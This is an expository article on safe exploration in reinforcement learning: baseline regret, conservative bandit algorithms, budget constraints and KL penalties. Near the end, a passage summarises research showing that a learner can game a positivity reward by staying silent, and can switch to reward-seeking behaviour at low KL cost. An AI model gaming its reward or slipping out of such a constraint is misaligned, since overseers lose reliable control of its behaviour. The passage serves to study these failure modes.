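# Learning Against a Baseline Policy: Regret, Budgets and Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning

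## What it means to be judged against a baseline policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by acting. The program (the *learner*) takes an action, receives a numerical *reward* and adjusts what it does next. It starts without information about which actions bring high rewards, so it has to try some that turn out badly. If the learner runs a website or chooses medical treatments, people bear the consequences of those trials. *Safe exploration* refers to attempts to limit this harm.

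One way to set a limit is to compare the learner with a *baseline policy*, a known way of acting that is already in use or that its owners trust. Exploration then counts as safe if the learner's reward falls no more than an agreed amount below what the baseline would have earned. Most reinforcement learning theory uses the best possible policy for comparison instead. One line of algebra relates the two comparisons, but stating it requires some vocabulary.

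### Policies, episodes and value

The usual model of the learner's surroundings is the *Markov decision process*. At every step the environment is in some *state*, the learner picks an *action*, and the environment responds with a reward and a new state. The probabilities of that response depend only on the current state and action, not on how the learner got there. After a fixed number of steps $H$ the process starts over, and one such stretch is an *episode*. A *policy* is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a lottery over actions. Its *value* is the total reward it earns in an episode on average:

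$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h \;\middle|\; \text{the learner follows } \pi\right]$$

Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest value, and let $V^*$ be its value. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, show that finding $\pi^*$ is a routine calculation that starts at the last step and works backwards, picking the best action in every state. The calculation requires the rewards and the transition probabilities, and the learner knows neither.

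The simplest case, the *multi-armed bandit*, has a single state and episodes of one step. It is named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines that look alike but pay differently. The actions are the *arms*, and the value of an arm is its mean reward. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of a news site that picks a headline for each visitor and receives a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks. A poor headline can lose only that visitor's click, because the next visitor arrives regardless. With more states, an action can give a high reward now but leave the learner in a state from which good rewards are hard to reach or, in the worst case, from which it can never get back.

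### Why a learner has to explore

The learner sees only the reward of the action it took. Foster and Rakhlin use two arms to show what goes wrong if it ignores this. The first arm always pays 0.5. The second pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, so its mean is 0.75. A *greedy* learner tries each arm once and then always plays the one with the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, the second arm pays 0 on its first trial, and the learner never plays it again. The learner then earns, on average, 0.25 less per round than it would by playing the second arm.

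So the learner has to *explore*, meaning that it sometimes takes actions for the information and not for the expected reward. The crudest scheme tries every arm a fixed number of times and then commits to the apparent winner. This works in the long run, though Slivkins calls its performance during the exploration phase "just *terrible*". Better schemes keep track of how uncertain each estimate is. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner plans for $K$ rounds, and it has tried arm $a$ some $n(a)$ times with average reward $\hat\mu(a)$, then the true mean lies, with high probability, in the interval

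$$\hat\mu(a) \pm \sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{n(a)}}$$

The ends of this interval are the *lower* and *upper confidence bounds*. *Optimism under uncertainty* is the rule of always playing the arm with the highest upper bound. Suppose every interval contains its arm's true mean. The best arm's true mean is then no higher than its upper bound, which is no higher than the upper bound of the chosen arm. So the chosen arm can fall short of the best one by at most the width of its interval. Either the arm is nearly as good as the best, or its interval is wide and playing it narrows the interval. Foster and Rakhlin prove that the total loss from this rule grows roughly as $\sqrt{K}$, compared with $K^{2/3}$ for exploring first and committing afterwards.

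The same idea carries over to Markov decision processes, where it matters more. Foster and Rakhlin describe a "combination lock", a chain of states with a reward only at the far end. Each state has two actions, one that moves the learner forward and one that ends its chances of reaching the reward. A learner that tries actions at random needs about $2^H$ episodes to reach the reward once, or around a million if $H$ is 20. An optimistic learner does far better. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes the general method, which is to consider every environment consistent with the data so far and pick the most favourable one. The learner then plays the policy that would be best in that environment, called its *optimistic policy*.

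This rule does not refer to a policy already in use. Suppose $K$ is 1,000 and the learner has tried a familiar arm 500 times, with an average of 0.5, and a new arm 40 times, with an average of 0.2. The upper bounds are about 0.67 and 0.79, so the optimistic learner plays the new arm again. If the average stays at 0.2, it keeps doing so until the 64th try. Over a long run this exploration is worthwhile, but the losses come early. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) note that the same is true in Markov decision processes, where uncertainty is greatest at the start. A standard algorithm therefore acts almost at random at first, and no guarantee covers the policies it uses before it finds a good one.

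### Two regrets and the identity between them

The standard measure of a learner is its *regret to the best policy*. If the learner follows policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, its regret after $K$ episodes is

$$R_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^* - V^{\pi_k}\right)$$

The sum uses the policies' values rather than the rewards actually received, so an unlucky episode under a good policy adds nothing. This version is often called pseudo-regret in the bandit literature. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, prefer it for high-probability statements because it captures the risk of exploring without letting the noise of individual rewards obscure it. Low regret is equivalent to high expected total reward, since $K V^*$ is a constant that the learner cannot influence. Subtracting the total from this constant only provides a scale, which helps because a total reward of 584 is hard to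 judge without knowing that 600 was possible.

*Baseline regret* is the same sum with the baseline $\pi_b$ in place of the best policy:

$$B_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^{\pi_b} - V^{\pi_k}\right)$$

Baseline regret is positive while the learner is behind the baseline and negative once it has pulled ahead. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) used the term earlier for the related problem of computing, from an imperfect simulator, a policy that is sure to do at least as well as the baseline. Here, baseline regret is a sum over everything the learner does while it is still learning.

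Now split each term of the first sum at the baseline:

$$V^* - V^{\pi_k} = \left(V^* - V^{\pi_b}\right) + \left(V^{\pi_b} - V^{\pi_k}\right)$$

The first bracket is the same in every episode. It is the *baseline gap* $\Delta_0$, the amount by which the best policy beats the baseline. Summing over $K$ episodes gives

$$R_K = B_K + K\,\Delta_0$$

If a learner has zero baseline regret, the identity gives $R_K = K\Delta_0$, which is the baseline's own regret, so a learner that copies the baseline forever qualifies. Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) note in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* that protecting the baseline is easy on its own, because the learner can simply follow it. The greedy learner that gave up on the better arm also does well on this measure. If the baseline is the arm that always pays 0.5, the learner's single trial of the other arm was worth 0.75 in expectation,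 so its baseline regret stays at −0.25, slightly better than the baseline's. Meanwhile, its regret to the best arm grows by 0.25 every round.

A guarantee against the best policy does imply something about the baseline, but not much. Suppose an algorithm keeps $R_K$ below $C\sqrt{K}$ after any number of episodes, for some constant $C$. By the identity,

$$B_K \le C\sqrt{K} - K\,\Delta_0$$

The right-hand side rises at first, peaks at $C^2/(4\Delta_0)$, then falls below zero and stays there, so a good learner eventually overtakes any suboptimal baseline. The closer the baseline is to optimal (the smaller $\Delta_0$ is), the larger the shortfall the bound allows before then and the longer it may last. If the baseline is itself optimal, the bound never falls. This is only an upper limit, and a given algorithm may do much better. But a standard regret guarantee gives very little reassurance to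 someone who already runs a nearly optimal system.

The identity also implies that, for a fixed $K$, the two regrets always rank a set of learners in the same order, because the term $K\Delta_0$ is the same for every learner. Swapping one benchmark for the other at the end of a run changes only where zero lies. The baseline matters during the run, when the learner is required to stay near it after every episode $k$ and not only after the last. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) defines a learner as safe if, at every round, its regret to a perfect policy is no larger than the baseline's regret to that same policy. The perfect policy's reward appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves a comparison of the learner's reward with the baseline's.

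### Three runs of the same problem

Suppose the baseline has an expected return of 0.5 per episode and the best policy 0.6, so $\Delta_0$ is 0.1. An exploratory episode has an expected return of only 0.2, and 40 of them are enough to identify the best policy. Over 1,000 episodes, the best policy would have a total expected return of 600 and the baseline 500.

Run A plays the baseline throughout. Run B explores for the first 40 episodes and then plays the best policy for the other 960. Run C plays the baseline for 200 episodes, explores for 40, and plays the best policy for the remaining 760.

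| | Total reward | Regret to the best | Baseline regret | Furthest behind the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 500 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Run B | 584 | 16 | −84 | 12, after episode 40 |
| Run C | 564 | 36 | −64 | 12, after episode 240 |

In every row, the regret to the best policy exceeds the baseline regret by 100, because the best policy earns 0.1 more per episode than the baseline over 1,000 episodes. Run A never does worse than the baseline, but it has learned nothing.

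Run B is the best of the three by the usual measure, with a regret of 16, but total regret doesn't show when the loss occurred. Run B lost 0.4 per episode for the first 40 episodes and nothing after that. In those 40 episodes the learner earned 8, where the baseline would have earned 20, and its cumulative reward didn't catch up with the baseline's until episode 160. An operator who stopped the experiment after a month of poor results would have taken the loss from exploration without getting any benefit from it.

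Run C ends with 20 more regret than run B. Both runs lose 16 while exploring for 40 episodes. The other 20 of C's regret comes from its first 200 episodes, when it played a baseline policy worth 0.5 although a policy worth 0.6 existed. Caution therefore added 0.1, the baseline gap, to C's regret in each of those episodes. The same 200 episodes would have added 2 with a baseline worth 0.59 and 60 with one worth 0.3.

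For its 20, C got a smaller shortfall as a share of the baseline's total, but not as an amount. Its deepest shortfall is 12, the same as in run B. At its lowest point, C has 108 where the baseline would have 120, or 90%, while B at its lowest has 40%. Whether C's patience was worthwhile therefore depends on whether the operator's promise is worded as an amount or a share.

The example assumes that forty episodes are enough, which makes it easier than real problems. With rewards as noisy as clicks, the confidence intervals of a 0.5 arm and a 0.6 arm separate only when each has a half-width of about 0.05. By the formula above, with $K$ at 1,000, that takes about 5,500 tries of each arm, which is more than the number of episodes in the example.

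A strongly negative baseline regret also needs careful interpretation, because it can result from a weak baseline. Against a baseline worth 0.3, run B would score −284 with no change in its behavior. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026), which introduces the learning algorithm COMPASS-Hedge, plots this effect in an experiment with progressively weaker comparison strategies. As the comparison strategy weakens, the regret of both COMPASS-Hedge and Hedge, a standard algorithm, becomes more negative. The paper treats the comparison with the optimum as evidence of optimality and the comparison with the fixed strategy as evidence of safety. It seems right to read the two columns in the table the same way.

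### Why the baseline is known when the optimum is not

Nobody can fill in the "regret to the best" column outside a worked example. Computing $V^*$ requires either the true reward and transition probabilities or a trial of the best policy, and the operator uses a learner because they have neither. Theorems can bound regret to the best policy, but an operator cannot calculate it from a log.

A baseline policy, by contrast, is often already available. Jagerman and colleagues observe that most industrial settings have a production system that can serve as one; they use the example of a search engine whose current document ranking is acceptable but could be better. Hu and colleagues mention routing policies already in service and hand-tuned scheduling rules. Garcelon and colleagues expect that digital marketing, healthcare, finance and robotics also commonly have a reliable policy that may not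 be optimal. Long use also shows how well such a policy performs. Wu and colleagues initially assume that the learner knows the default arm's mean reward, because a company has had years to observe it, and *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) justifies the same assumption by citing historical data. An estimate from such data has some error and becomes outdated if conditions change, but it provides far more information than anyone has about $V^*$.

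Wu and colleagues describe a fictional company, Zonlex, whose engineers have refined its landing page for years. The manager suspects that another page would earn more and wants a bandit algorithm to find it. But Zonlex needs cash and can never afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue. The manager doesn't know how far the current page is from the best one, and so can't tell what a regret of 16 or 36 would mean for the company. The manager can, however, state the 10% limit before the experiment begins and check the accounts against it on any day while the experiment runs.

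## How to write down the promise not to fall below the baseline

Zonlex's manager could mean several things by "never more than 10% below current revenue." The 10% could refer to one day's revenue or to the total since the experiment began. The manager could check every evening or once a quarter, and might or might not count it as a violation when a good page has an unlucky day. A claim of safe exploration needs to include the exact formula, because a learner that satisfies one version of the promise can violate another, and some versions allow far more exploration.

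### A share or an amount

Wu and colleagues state the promise as a share of the baseline's cumulative reward. In terms of policy values, the learner must satisfy

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} V^{\pi_j} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,k\,V^{\pi_b} \quad \text{for every } k \le K$$

where the *tolerance* $\alpha$ is 0.1 for Zonlex. The left side minus the right side is the learner's *budget*, and the learner keeps the promise as long as the budget stays at or above zero. An episode of baseline play adds $\alpha V^{\pi_b}$ to it. In the three runs described earlier, the baseline is worth 0.5, so the floor rises by 0.45 per episode. Each baseline episode adds 0.05 to the budget and each exploratory episode, worth 0.2, takes 0.25 away. One exploratory episode therefore costs five baseline episodes, which is why run C waited 200 episodes before exploring for 40.

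The baseline's value may also change from round to round, for example because visitors differ. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) handles this by adding up the baseline's expected reward in each round, given that round's circumstances. The learner knows these expected rewards in advance.

The alternative is an absolute allowance $\kappa$ for the baseline regret:

$$B_k \le \kappa \quad \text{for every } k \le K$$

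Under this version, the budget is $\kappa - B_k$. Playing the baseline doesn't change it, and only a policy better than the baseline can refill it, so playing the baseline first doesn't help run C. Both runs pass with an allowance of 12 and fail with an allowance of 11. With 11, C would still fail even if it played the baseline for 10,000 episodes first.

The two versions also diverge over time. The share version permits a shortfall of $\alpha k V^{\pi_b}$, which is 5 after 100 episodes, 50 after 1,000 and 500 after 10,000. A learner that settled on a policy worth 0.45 would satisfy the 10% constraint forever while its baseline regret grew without limit. Proving that an algorithm satisfies the share constraint therefore doesn't prove that it ever stops losing to the baseline, and proving that it does stop requires a separate bound on its regret.

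### Where zero lies

A limit set as a share of the baseline's reward also depends on where the reward scale starts. Suppose the operator adds 1 to every reward in the example. The baseline is now worth 1.5, an exploratory episode 1.2 and the best policy 1.6. The differences between policies are unchanged, so the problem is the same. But the 10% floor now rises by 1.35 per episode, so a baseline episode adds 0.15 to the budget and an exploratory episode subtracts 0.15. Run C now needs 40 baseline episodes before it explores, instead of 200.

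If $V^{e}$ is the value of an exploratory episode, the number of baseline episodes needed to pay for it is

$$\frac{V^{\pi_b} - V^{e}}{\alpha V^{\pi_b}} - 1$$

Only the denominator depends on the zero point of the reward scale. If the operator adds 2.5 to every reward, the learner needs no baseline episodes and can explore in every episode without breaking the promise. If the operator subtracts 0.4, each exploratory episode needs 29 baseline episodes, so 40 exploratory episodes need 1,160, more than the whole run contains. The formula fails when the baseline's value is negative. A baseline worth −1 has a floor of −0.9, so even the baseline falls below it.

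This can easily happen with real data. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) tested their methods on joke ratings from −10 to 10. They normalized the mean rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and set $\alpha$ to 0.01. If the normalization maps −10 to 0 and 10 to 1, a baseline joke rated 2 becomes 0.6, and 1% of 0.6 is 0.12 points on the original scale. One percent of the original rating would be 0.02 points, so the same 1% allows a loss six times as large after rescaling.

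Adding a constant to every reward changes what a percentage allowance permits, but it doesn't affect an absolute allowance, because the constant cancels when the baseline's reward is subtracted from the learner's. An absolute allowance depends on the unit, so 12 dollars becomes 1,200 when the operator counts in cents, but few people would miss that. A percentage seems reasonable for revenue, where zero means that no money came in. For ratings or satisfaction scores, which have no natural zero, an absolute amount is safer.

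### When to check

Both formulas apply after every episode. An operator could instead check at intervals, or only at the end. In the opposite direction, they could require each episode's policy to be nearly as good as the baseline by itself:

$$V^{\pi_k} \ge (1-\alpha)\,V^{\pi_b} \quad \text{for every } k \le K$$

Under this version, no number of good episodes before or after a bad one can make up for it. The table shows whether the two exploring runs satisfy each version, with a 10% tolerance except where it gives an amount. Run A, which only plays the baseline, satisfies them all.

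| Promise | Run B (explores at once) | Run C (waits 200 episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative share, after every episode | Fails from episode 1 to episode 106 | Passes, with nothing to spare at episode 240 |
| Cumulative share, every 100 episodes | Fails the first check, with 44 against a floor of 45 | Passes |
| Cumulative share, every 240 episodes | Passes | Passes, with nothing to spare at the first check |
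| Cumulative share, at the end only | Passes, with 584 against a floor of 450 | Passes, with 564 against 450 |
| Allowance of 12, after every episode | Passes, with nothing to spare at episode 40 | Passes, with nothing to spare at episode 240 |
| Floor of 0.45 in each episode | Fails in episodes 1 to 40 | Fails in episodes 201 to 240 |

A learner can satisfy the last row and still explore if it decides at random whether to explore. For example, it could roll a die before each episode and explore only on a six. The value of this policy, averaged over the die rolls, is exactly 0.45. Designing good policies of this kind is harder when the values are unknown, which is the problem that algorithms for per-episode floors address. Because a policy's value is an average, a floor on it doesn't stop an individual episode from going badly.

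Cumulative promises have a different weakness, which is that they let earlier gains offset later losses. By episode 1,000, run B has a surplus of 134 over its 10% floor. It could then go back to policies worth 0.2 for 536 episodes without violating the cumulative share constraint. If those episodes affect new customers or patients, those people don't benefit from the earlier gains.

Garcelon and colleagues study checkpoints in detail. Before each action, their algorithm, CLUCB2T, checks whether the learner would pass the next checkpoint if it took that action and then played the baseline until then. In the example, a checkpoint after episode 240 allows the first 40 exploratory episodes, because 40 episodes at 0.2 and 200 at 0.5 add up to 108, which is exactly the floor. After those 40 episodes the learner has found the best policy, so it can follow run B without returning to the baseline.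 In real problems the values in this calculation are unknown, so the algorithm uses cautious estimates of them.

Garcelon and colleagues prove that the extra regret due to the constraint shrinks as the checkpoints move further apart. Beyond a certain spacing, which grows roughly as $1/\alpha^2$, it disappears from their bound. It also shrank with wider spacing in their simulations, but a small difference from the unconstrained algorithm remained even with a single check at the end of 20,000 rounds, because the cautious estimates still ruled out some useful actions. The learner has to know the schedule, or at least the shortest possible interval between checks. If checks can come at any time, it must be ready for one after every step, so unannounced checks restrict exploration as much as continuous checking does.

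Less encouragingly, Wu and colleagues prove that checking only at the end can't improve the best possible worst-case regret guarantee. This is compatible with Garcelon and colleagues' finding because, roughly speaking, the extra regret from caution disappears from their bound only in runs so long that the ordinary regret from learning already dominates the worst case. Checking less often can still save a lot of regret on a particular problem.

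### Expected rewards and actual rewards

So far the formulas have used the values of policies, which average out luck. A company's bank account contains the rewards that actually arrived. If $r_j$ is the reward received in episode $j$, the *realized* version of the share constraint is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j \ge (1-\alpha)\,k\,V^{\pi_b} \quad \text{for every } k \le K$$

A promise about the rewards actually received can be much stricter than one about expected rewards. Suppose each episode is one visitor, who clicks with probability 0.5 under the baseline. Even a learner that only copies the baseline has a 50% chance of getting no click in its first episode, which puts its total of 0 below the floor of 0.45. Allowing a shortfall of 12 clicks prevents these early violations, but over 1,000 episodes the same learner still has about a 43% chance of falling more than 12 clicks behind the baseline's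 average total at some point.

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) avoids this by assuming that the baseline's reward is known and constant. In its example, an investor's baseline is a bank deposit and the alternatives are stocks. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the lowest reward a new action can give is zero. The paper's algorithm, GenCB, explores only if the total reward so far would still satisfy the constraint after one more round with zero reward. Otherwise, it plays the baseline.

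With a constant baseline reward of 0.5 and a 10% tolerance, GenCB plays the baseline nine times and collects 4.5, which equals the floor for ten rounds. It can then try one new action in round 10. If the reward is 0, it must play the baseline nine more times before exploring again. If the reward is 1, the total is 5.5 and the floor for round 11 is 4.95, so it can explore again immediately. The guarantee holds with certainty and requires no confidence intervals.

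Du and colleagues prove that keeping the promise with certainty adds only a fixed amount of expected regret, however long the run. Their method also did better than earlier ones in their experiments, partly because it uses an exact record of actual rewards instead of a pessimistic lower confidence bound on past performance. This is possible because the baseline is constant. They can relax that assumption to allow a baseline whose reward varies within a known range above zero, but a baseline that sometimes earns nothing, like a web page, doesn't qualify.

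### In expectation or with high probability

Using values instead of actual rewards doesn't remove all the randomness. The learner chooses its policies from noisy data, so two runs of the same algorithm can follow different policies, and one may break the promise while the other keeps it. Wu and colleagues consider two versions of the constraint. It can hold *with high probability*, meaning that at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of runs never break it, or *in expectation*, meaning that the average over all possible runs stays above the floor.

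The second promise, which holds only in expectation, is weak for someone who will run the algorithm once. Suppose a learner plays the baseline in nine runs out of ten and a policy worth 0.2 throughout the tenth. Its average value is 0.47 per episode, above the floor of 0.45, so it keeps the promise. But one operator in ten loses 60% of their revenue. This learner would break a high-probability promise with $\delta = 0.05$, but a learner that played the bad policy in only one run in twenty would keep it, however bad that policy was.

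Making $\delta$ tiny widens the confidence intervals and makes the learner more cautious, but as Du and colleagues point out, the extra regret grows only with $\ln(1/\delta)$. Going from one failure in twenty to one in a million makes that logarithm about 4.6 times as large. This is often worth the extra regret, but only if the statistical assumptions behind the intervals are wrong less than once in a million times, so I would worry about those assumptions first.

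### A budget with no baseline to fall back on

In all of these versions the learner can retreat to the baseline when its budget runs low. Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer (2026), in *SHPRR*, study a trial in which it can't. The learner knows the baseline's average reward but never plays it, as when a team tests new candidates on a slice of traffic and leaves the production system out of the test. The promise is an allowance on realized rewards:

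$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(V^{\pi_b} - r_j\right) \le \kappa \quad \text{after every pull } k$$

The budget grows when a reward is above the baseline's average and shrinks when it is below. The trial must stop when too little remains to cover another bad result. It also has a maximum number of pulls, because a learner that found a good arm could otherwise continue forever. The goal is to identify the best arm at the end, not to maximize reward during the trial.

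SHPRR builds on *sequential halving*, which tries all remaining arms equally often, drops the worse half and repeats. Bad arms use up the most budget and are most numerous in the early phases, so Nouli and colleagues give those phases a larger share. A phase with $n$ remaining arms gets a share proportional to $n^{\rho}$, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. For eight arms and $\rho = 1$, the three phases get 57%, 29% and 14%. Any unused budget carries over.

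In one simulated problem with a budget of 384, SHPRR with $\rho = 0.9$ found the best arm in 93% of runs, compared with 53% for a version that divided the budget equally between phases. It did worse than a competitor (about 90% against 99.8%) when one arm was good and all the others were equally bad, because early and late phases then use similar amounts of the budget. The theorem on its error rate applies to a variant that discards data from earlier phases, but the tested version keeps that data. The algorithm never exceeds the limit $\kappa$, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and it always holds back enough for one more pull. The limit covers only the trial, so if the algorithm names the wrong arm and the team deploys it, the losses that follow don't count against $\kappa$.

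### Staying close in behavior

Another common way to keep a learner near a trusted policy is to penalize it for acting differently. The usual measure of difference is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a single choice of action, the divergence of a policy $\pi$ from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

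and its unit is the *nat*. The formula contains no rewards, so it measures closeness in behavior and not in value. Suppose the reference takes a ruinous action with probability 0.001. A learner raises this to 0.01 and scales the other probabilities down to make room. The divergence is $0.01\ln 10 + 0.99\ln(0.99/0.999)$, or about 0.014 nats. If the action costs 100, the expected loss rises from 0.1 to 1 per episode, and the increase alone exceeds everything a baseline worth 0.5 earns. The reverse also happens: a headline that the reference never uses may attract just as many clicks, but choosing it makes the divergence infinite.

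If rewards lie in a known range, a small KL divergence limits the loss of value. By Pinsker's inequality, the loss is at most the width of the range times $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. For a divergence of 0.014 nats, this is about 0.08 when rewards run from 0 to 1, but about 8 when the range is 100 wide. The bound is therefore least useful when ruin is possible, because the range must then be wide enough to include very large losses.

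Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a learner that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = V^{\pi} - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where a smaller $\eta$ means a stronger penalty. They prove that its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, both in bandits and in Markov decision processes, where earlier analyses gave a square root. The penalty makes the objective curved around its optimum, so an error $e$ in the estimated rewards costs about $\eta e^2$ instead of $e$. Errors shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$, and the sum of their squares grows only logarithmically. The proof assumes that the true reward function (or, with several steps, the value function) belongs to a class that the learner knows in advance.

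But this regret is measured against the policy that maximizes $J$, not the one with the highest expected reward. Suppose the reference plays an arm with mean reward 0.5 with probability 0.9 and an arm with mean reward 0.6 otherwise. With $\eta = 10$, the policy that maximizes $J$ plays the better arm only 23% of the time and has an expected reward of about 0.52. A learner that followed this policy from the start would have zero regret by Zhao and colleagues' measure, but a regret of about 77 against the best arm after 1,000 rounds. A logarithmic bound for the penalized problem is not an improvement on a square-root bound for the ordinary one, because the two bounds apply to different kinds of regret.

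The theorem also bounds baseline regret, the learner's total shortfall against the reference policy. The reference incurs no penalty, so its value equals $J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is no higher than the maximum of $J$. The learner's value is at least its own $J$, so its total shortfall is no larger than its penalized regret. However, the operator can't choose the allowed shortfall, which grows slowly over time. In a lay summary of the work, Zhao and colleagues go further and say that the technique prevents drastic failures during learning. The theorem doesn't support this, because it assumes mean rewards between 0 and 1, which already rules out a drastic failure in any single round.

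Every floor on value relies on the reward to measure harm, so if the reward leaves something out, a learner can do damage while appearing to beat the baseline. Keeping the learner's behavior close to the baseline's has an advantage here, because it might prevent such damage. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows how this protection can fail when the reference policy only imitates the policy that people trust. This is normal for language models, whose reference policy is a model trained to predict human text.

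Small divergences don't add up the way distances do. Suppose a trusted person never takes a ruinous action, and an imitator gives it a probability of 0.001 because it can't rule the action out. The person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats. If a learner takes the action with probability 0.01, its divergence from the imitator is also small, at 0.014 nats, but its divergence from the person is infinite because the person never takes that action.

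Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that weighs every computable explanation of the person's behavior and favors short ones. One explanation is that the person acts normally until some event happens for the first time and then does whatever earns the most reward. Data from before the event can't count against this explanation. If describing the event and the switch takes 20 extra bits, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary explanation. A learner can then adopt the reward-seeking behavior for the rest of its life with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

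They also tested the idea on Mixtral, an openly available language model. The learner played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive, with a total divergence from the original model of at most 10 or 20 nats per conversation. It learned to say nothing, which was a dependable strategy because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Most of the divergence occurred in the first few silent turns, after which the model continued the pattern of silence. When another language model compared transcripts, it chose the original teacher over the 20-nat version 89% of the time. This is a mild failure, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their systems were too weak to test the theorem directly. The result does support their advice to limit the total divergence over a conversation instead of the average per word, since a learner can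 diverge sharply to switch behavior and then continue with little further divergence.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation assigns to it. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, a learner close to this imitator is at least as close to the trusted person. Because the imitator uses the lowest probabilities, they may add up to less than one, and the learner has to ask for help with the remaining probability. Cohen and colleagues don't yet have a practical way to compute such an imitator for a large model.

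## How to explore on a budget when actions have no later consequences

Run C in the earlier example could play the baseline for exactly 200 episodes because the example gave the value of an exploratory episode in advance. A real learner has to decide whether an action fits its budget before it knows what the action is worth. This is the main difficulty in a bandit problem, because an action affects only the reward of its own round. Wu and colleagues worked out the standard solution, and most later methods change one of its parts.

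In their setting, the cumulative share constraint must hold after every round. The baseline is a single arm with mean reward $\mu_0$. In the rest of this section, $n$ is the number of rounds and $K$ is the number of arms besides the baseline. All mean rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### Saving first and learning later

One simple option for Zonlex's manager is to experiment on 10% of the traffic. Revenue then falls by at most 10%, even if the experimental pages earn nothing. But if the best page is only slightly better than the next one, finding it with a tenth of the traffic may take very long, and the manager has to guess when to stop. Another option is to keep the current page until the money already earned covers the floor for the whole planning period, which takes four and a half years for a five-year plan.

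BudgetFirst, an algorithm that Wu and colleagues describe as naive, shortens the wait by using a regret guarantee. With high probability, the total loss of a standard optimistic learner over $n$ rounds stays below a bound $R_{\text{worst}}$, which grows roughly as $\sqrt{Kn}$. The learner therefore only needs a budget that covers this loss. Each round of baseline play adds $\alpha\mu_0$, so it plays the baseline for

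$$t_0 = \frac{R_{\text{worst}}}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

rounds and then explores without further checks. Every round of saving costs the baseline gap $\Delta_0$, so the total regret can reach

$$R_{\text{worst}}\left(1+\frac{\Delta_0}{\alpha\mu_0}\right)$$

In the worst case $\Delta_0$ is a sizeable fraction of 1, and the constraint multiplies the regret by about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$. With a 10% tolerance and a baseline worth 0.5, $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$ is 20, and the factor in brackets is 3 if the best arm is worth 0.6 and 11 if it is worth 1.

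The wait also depends on the length of the run. Planning for four times as many rounds doubles the wait, even if a few hundred tries would have been enough to find the best arm. In a short run, the learner may never explore. Over 10,000 rounds, this baseline can add at most 500 to the budget. With four other arms and a failure probability $\delta$ of 1 in 10,000, $R_{\text{worst}}$ is about 680 even if the constant that Wu and colleagues leave unspecified is only 1, so BudgetFirst would play the baseline for the whole run.

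### Spending whenever the budget allows

Conservative UCB, their main algorithm, mixes saving and exploring (UCB stands for upper confidence bound). In round $t$ it does the following:

1. It computes a confidence interval for each arm other than the baseline. If the learner has tried an arm $s$ times, the interval extends $\sqrt{\psi(s)/s}$ to either side of the average reward, where $\psi(s) = 2\ln(Ks^3/\delta)$. No mean is below 0, so it raises any negative lower bound to 0.
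2. It finds the optimistic arm $J$, the one with the highest upper bound.
3. It computes a lower confidence bound on the budget that would remain after playing $J$. If $T_i$ counts the plays of arm $i$ so far and $\lambda_i$ is that arm's current lower bound, this is
$$\xi_t = T_0\mu_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{K} T_i\lambda_i + \lambda_J - (1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0$$
4. If $\xi_t$ is zero or more, it plays $J$. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

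Conservative UCB explores very slowly at first. An untried arm has a lower bound of 0, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\mu_0 = 0.5$ each try requires nine baseline rounds to offset it. GenCB requires that many only when a try earns nothing, but Conservative UCB requires them for every try until the arm's lower bound rises above 0. With four arms and $\delta$ at 1 in 10,000, an arm with a mean of 0.6 needs about 142 tries to reach that point. Each of those tries adds 0.15 to the true budget, but the algorithm can't yet include that gain in its estimate.

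The budget estimate later improves quickly because the sum in step 3 uses the current lower bounds for all past plays. When another play narrows an arm's interval, the learner also revalues every earlier play of that arm, so the estimate can rise while the learner is exploring.

### How many baseline plays it takes

Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, Conservative UCB keeps the promise after every round and has a regret to the best arm of order

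$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

where $L = \psi(n)$ grows with the logarithm of $n$. The first term is the usual regret of an optimistic learner. The second is the price of the constraint, which is now an addition instead of a multiplication.

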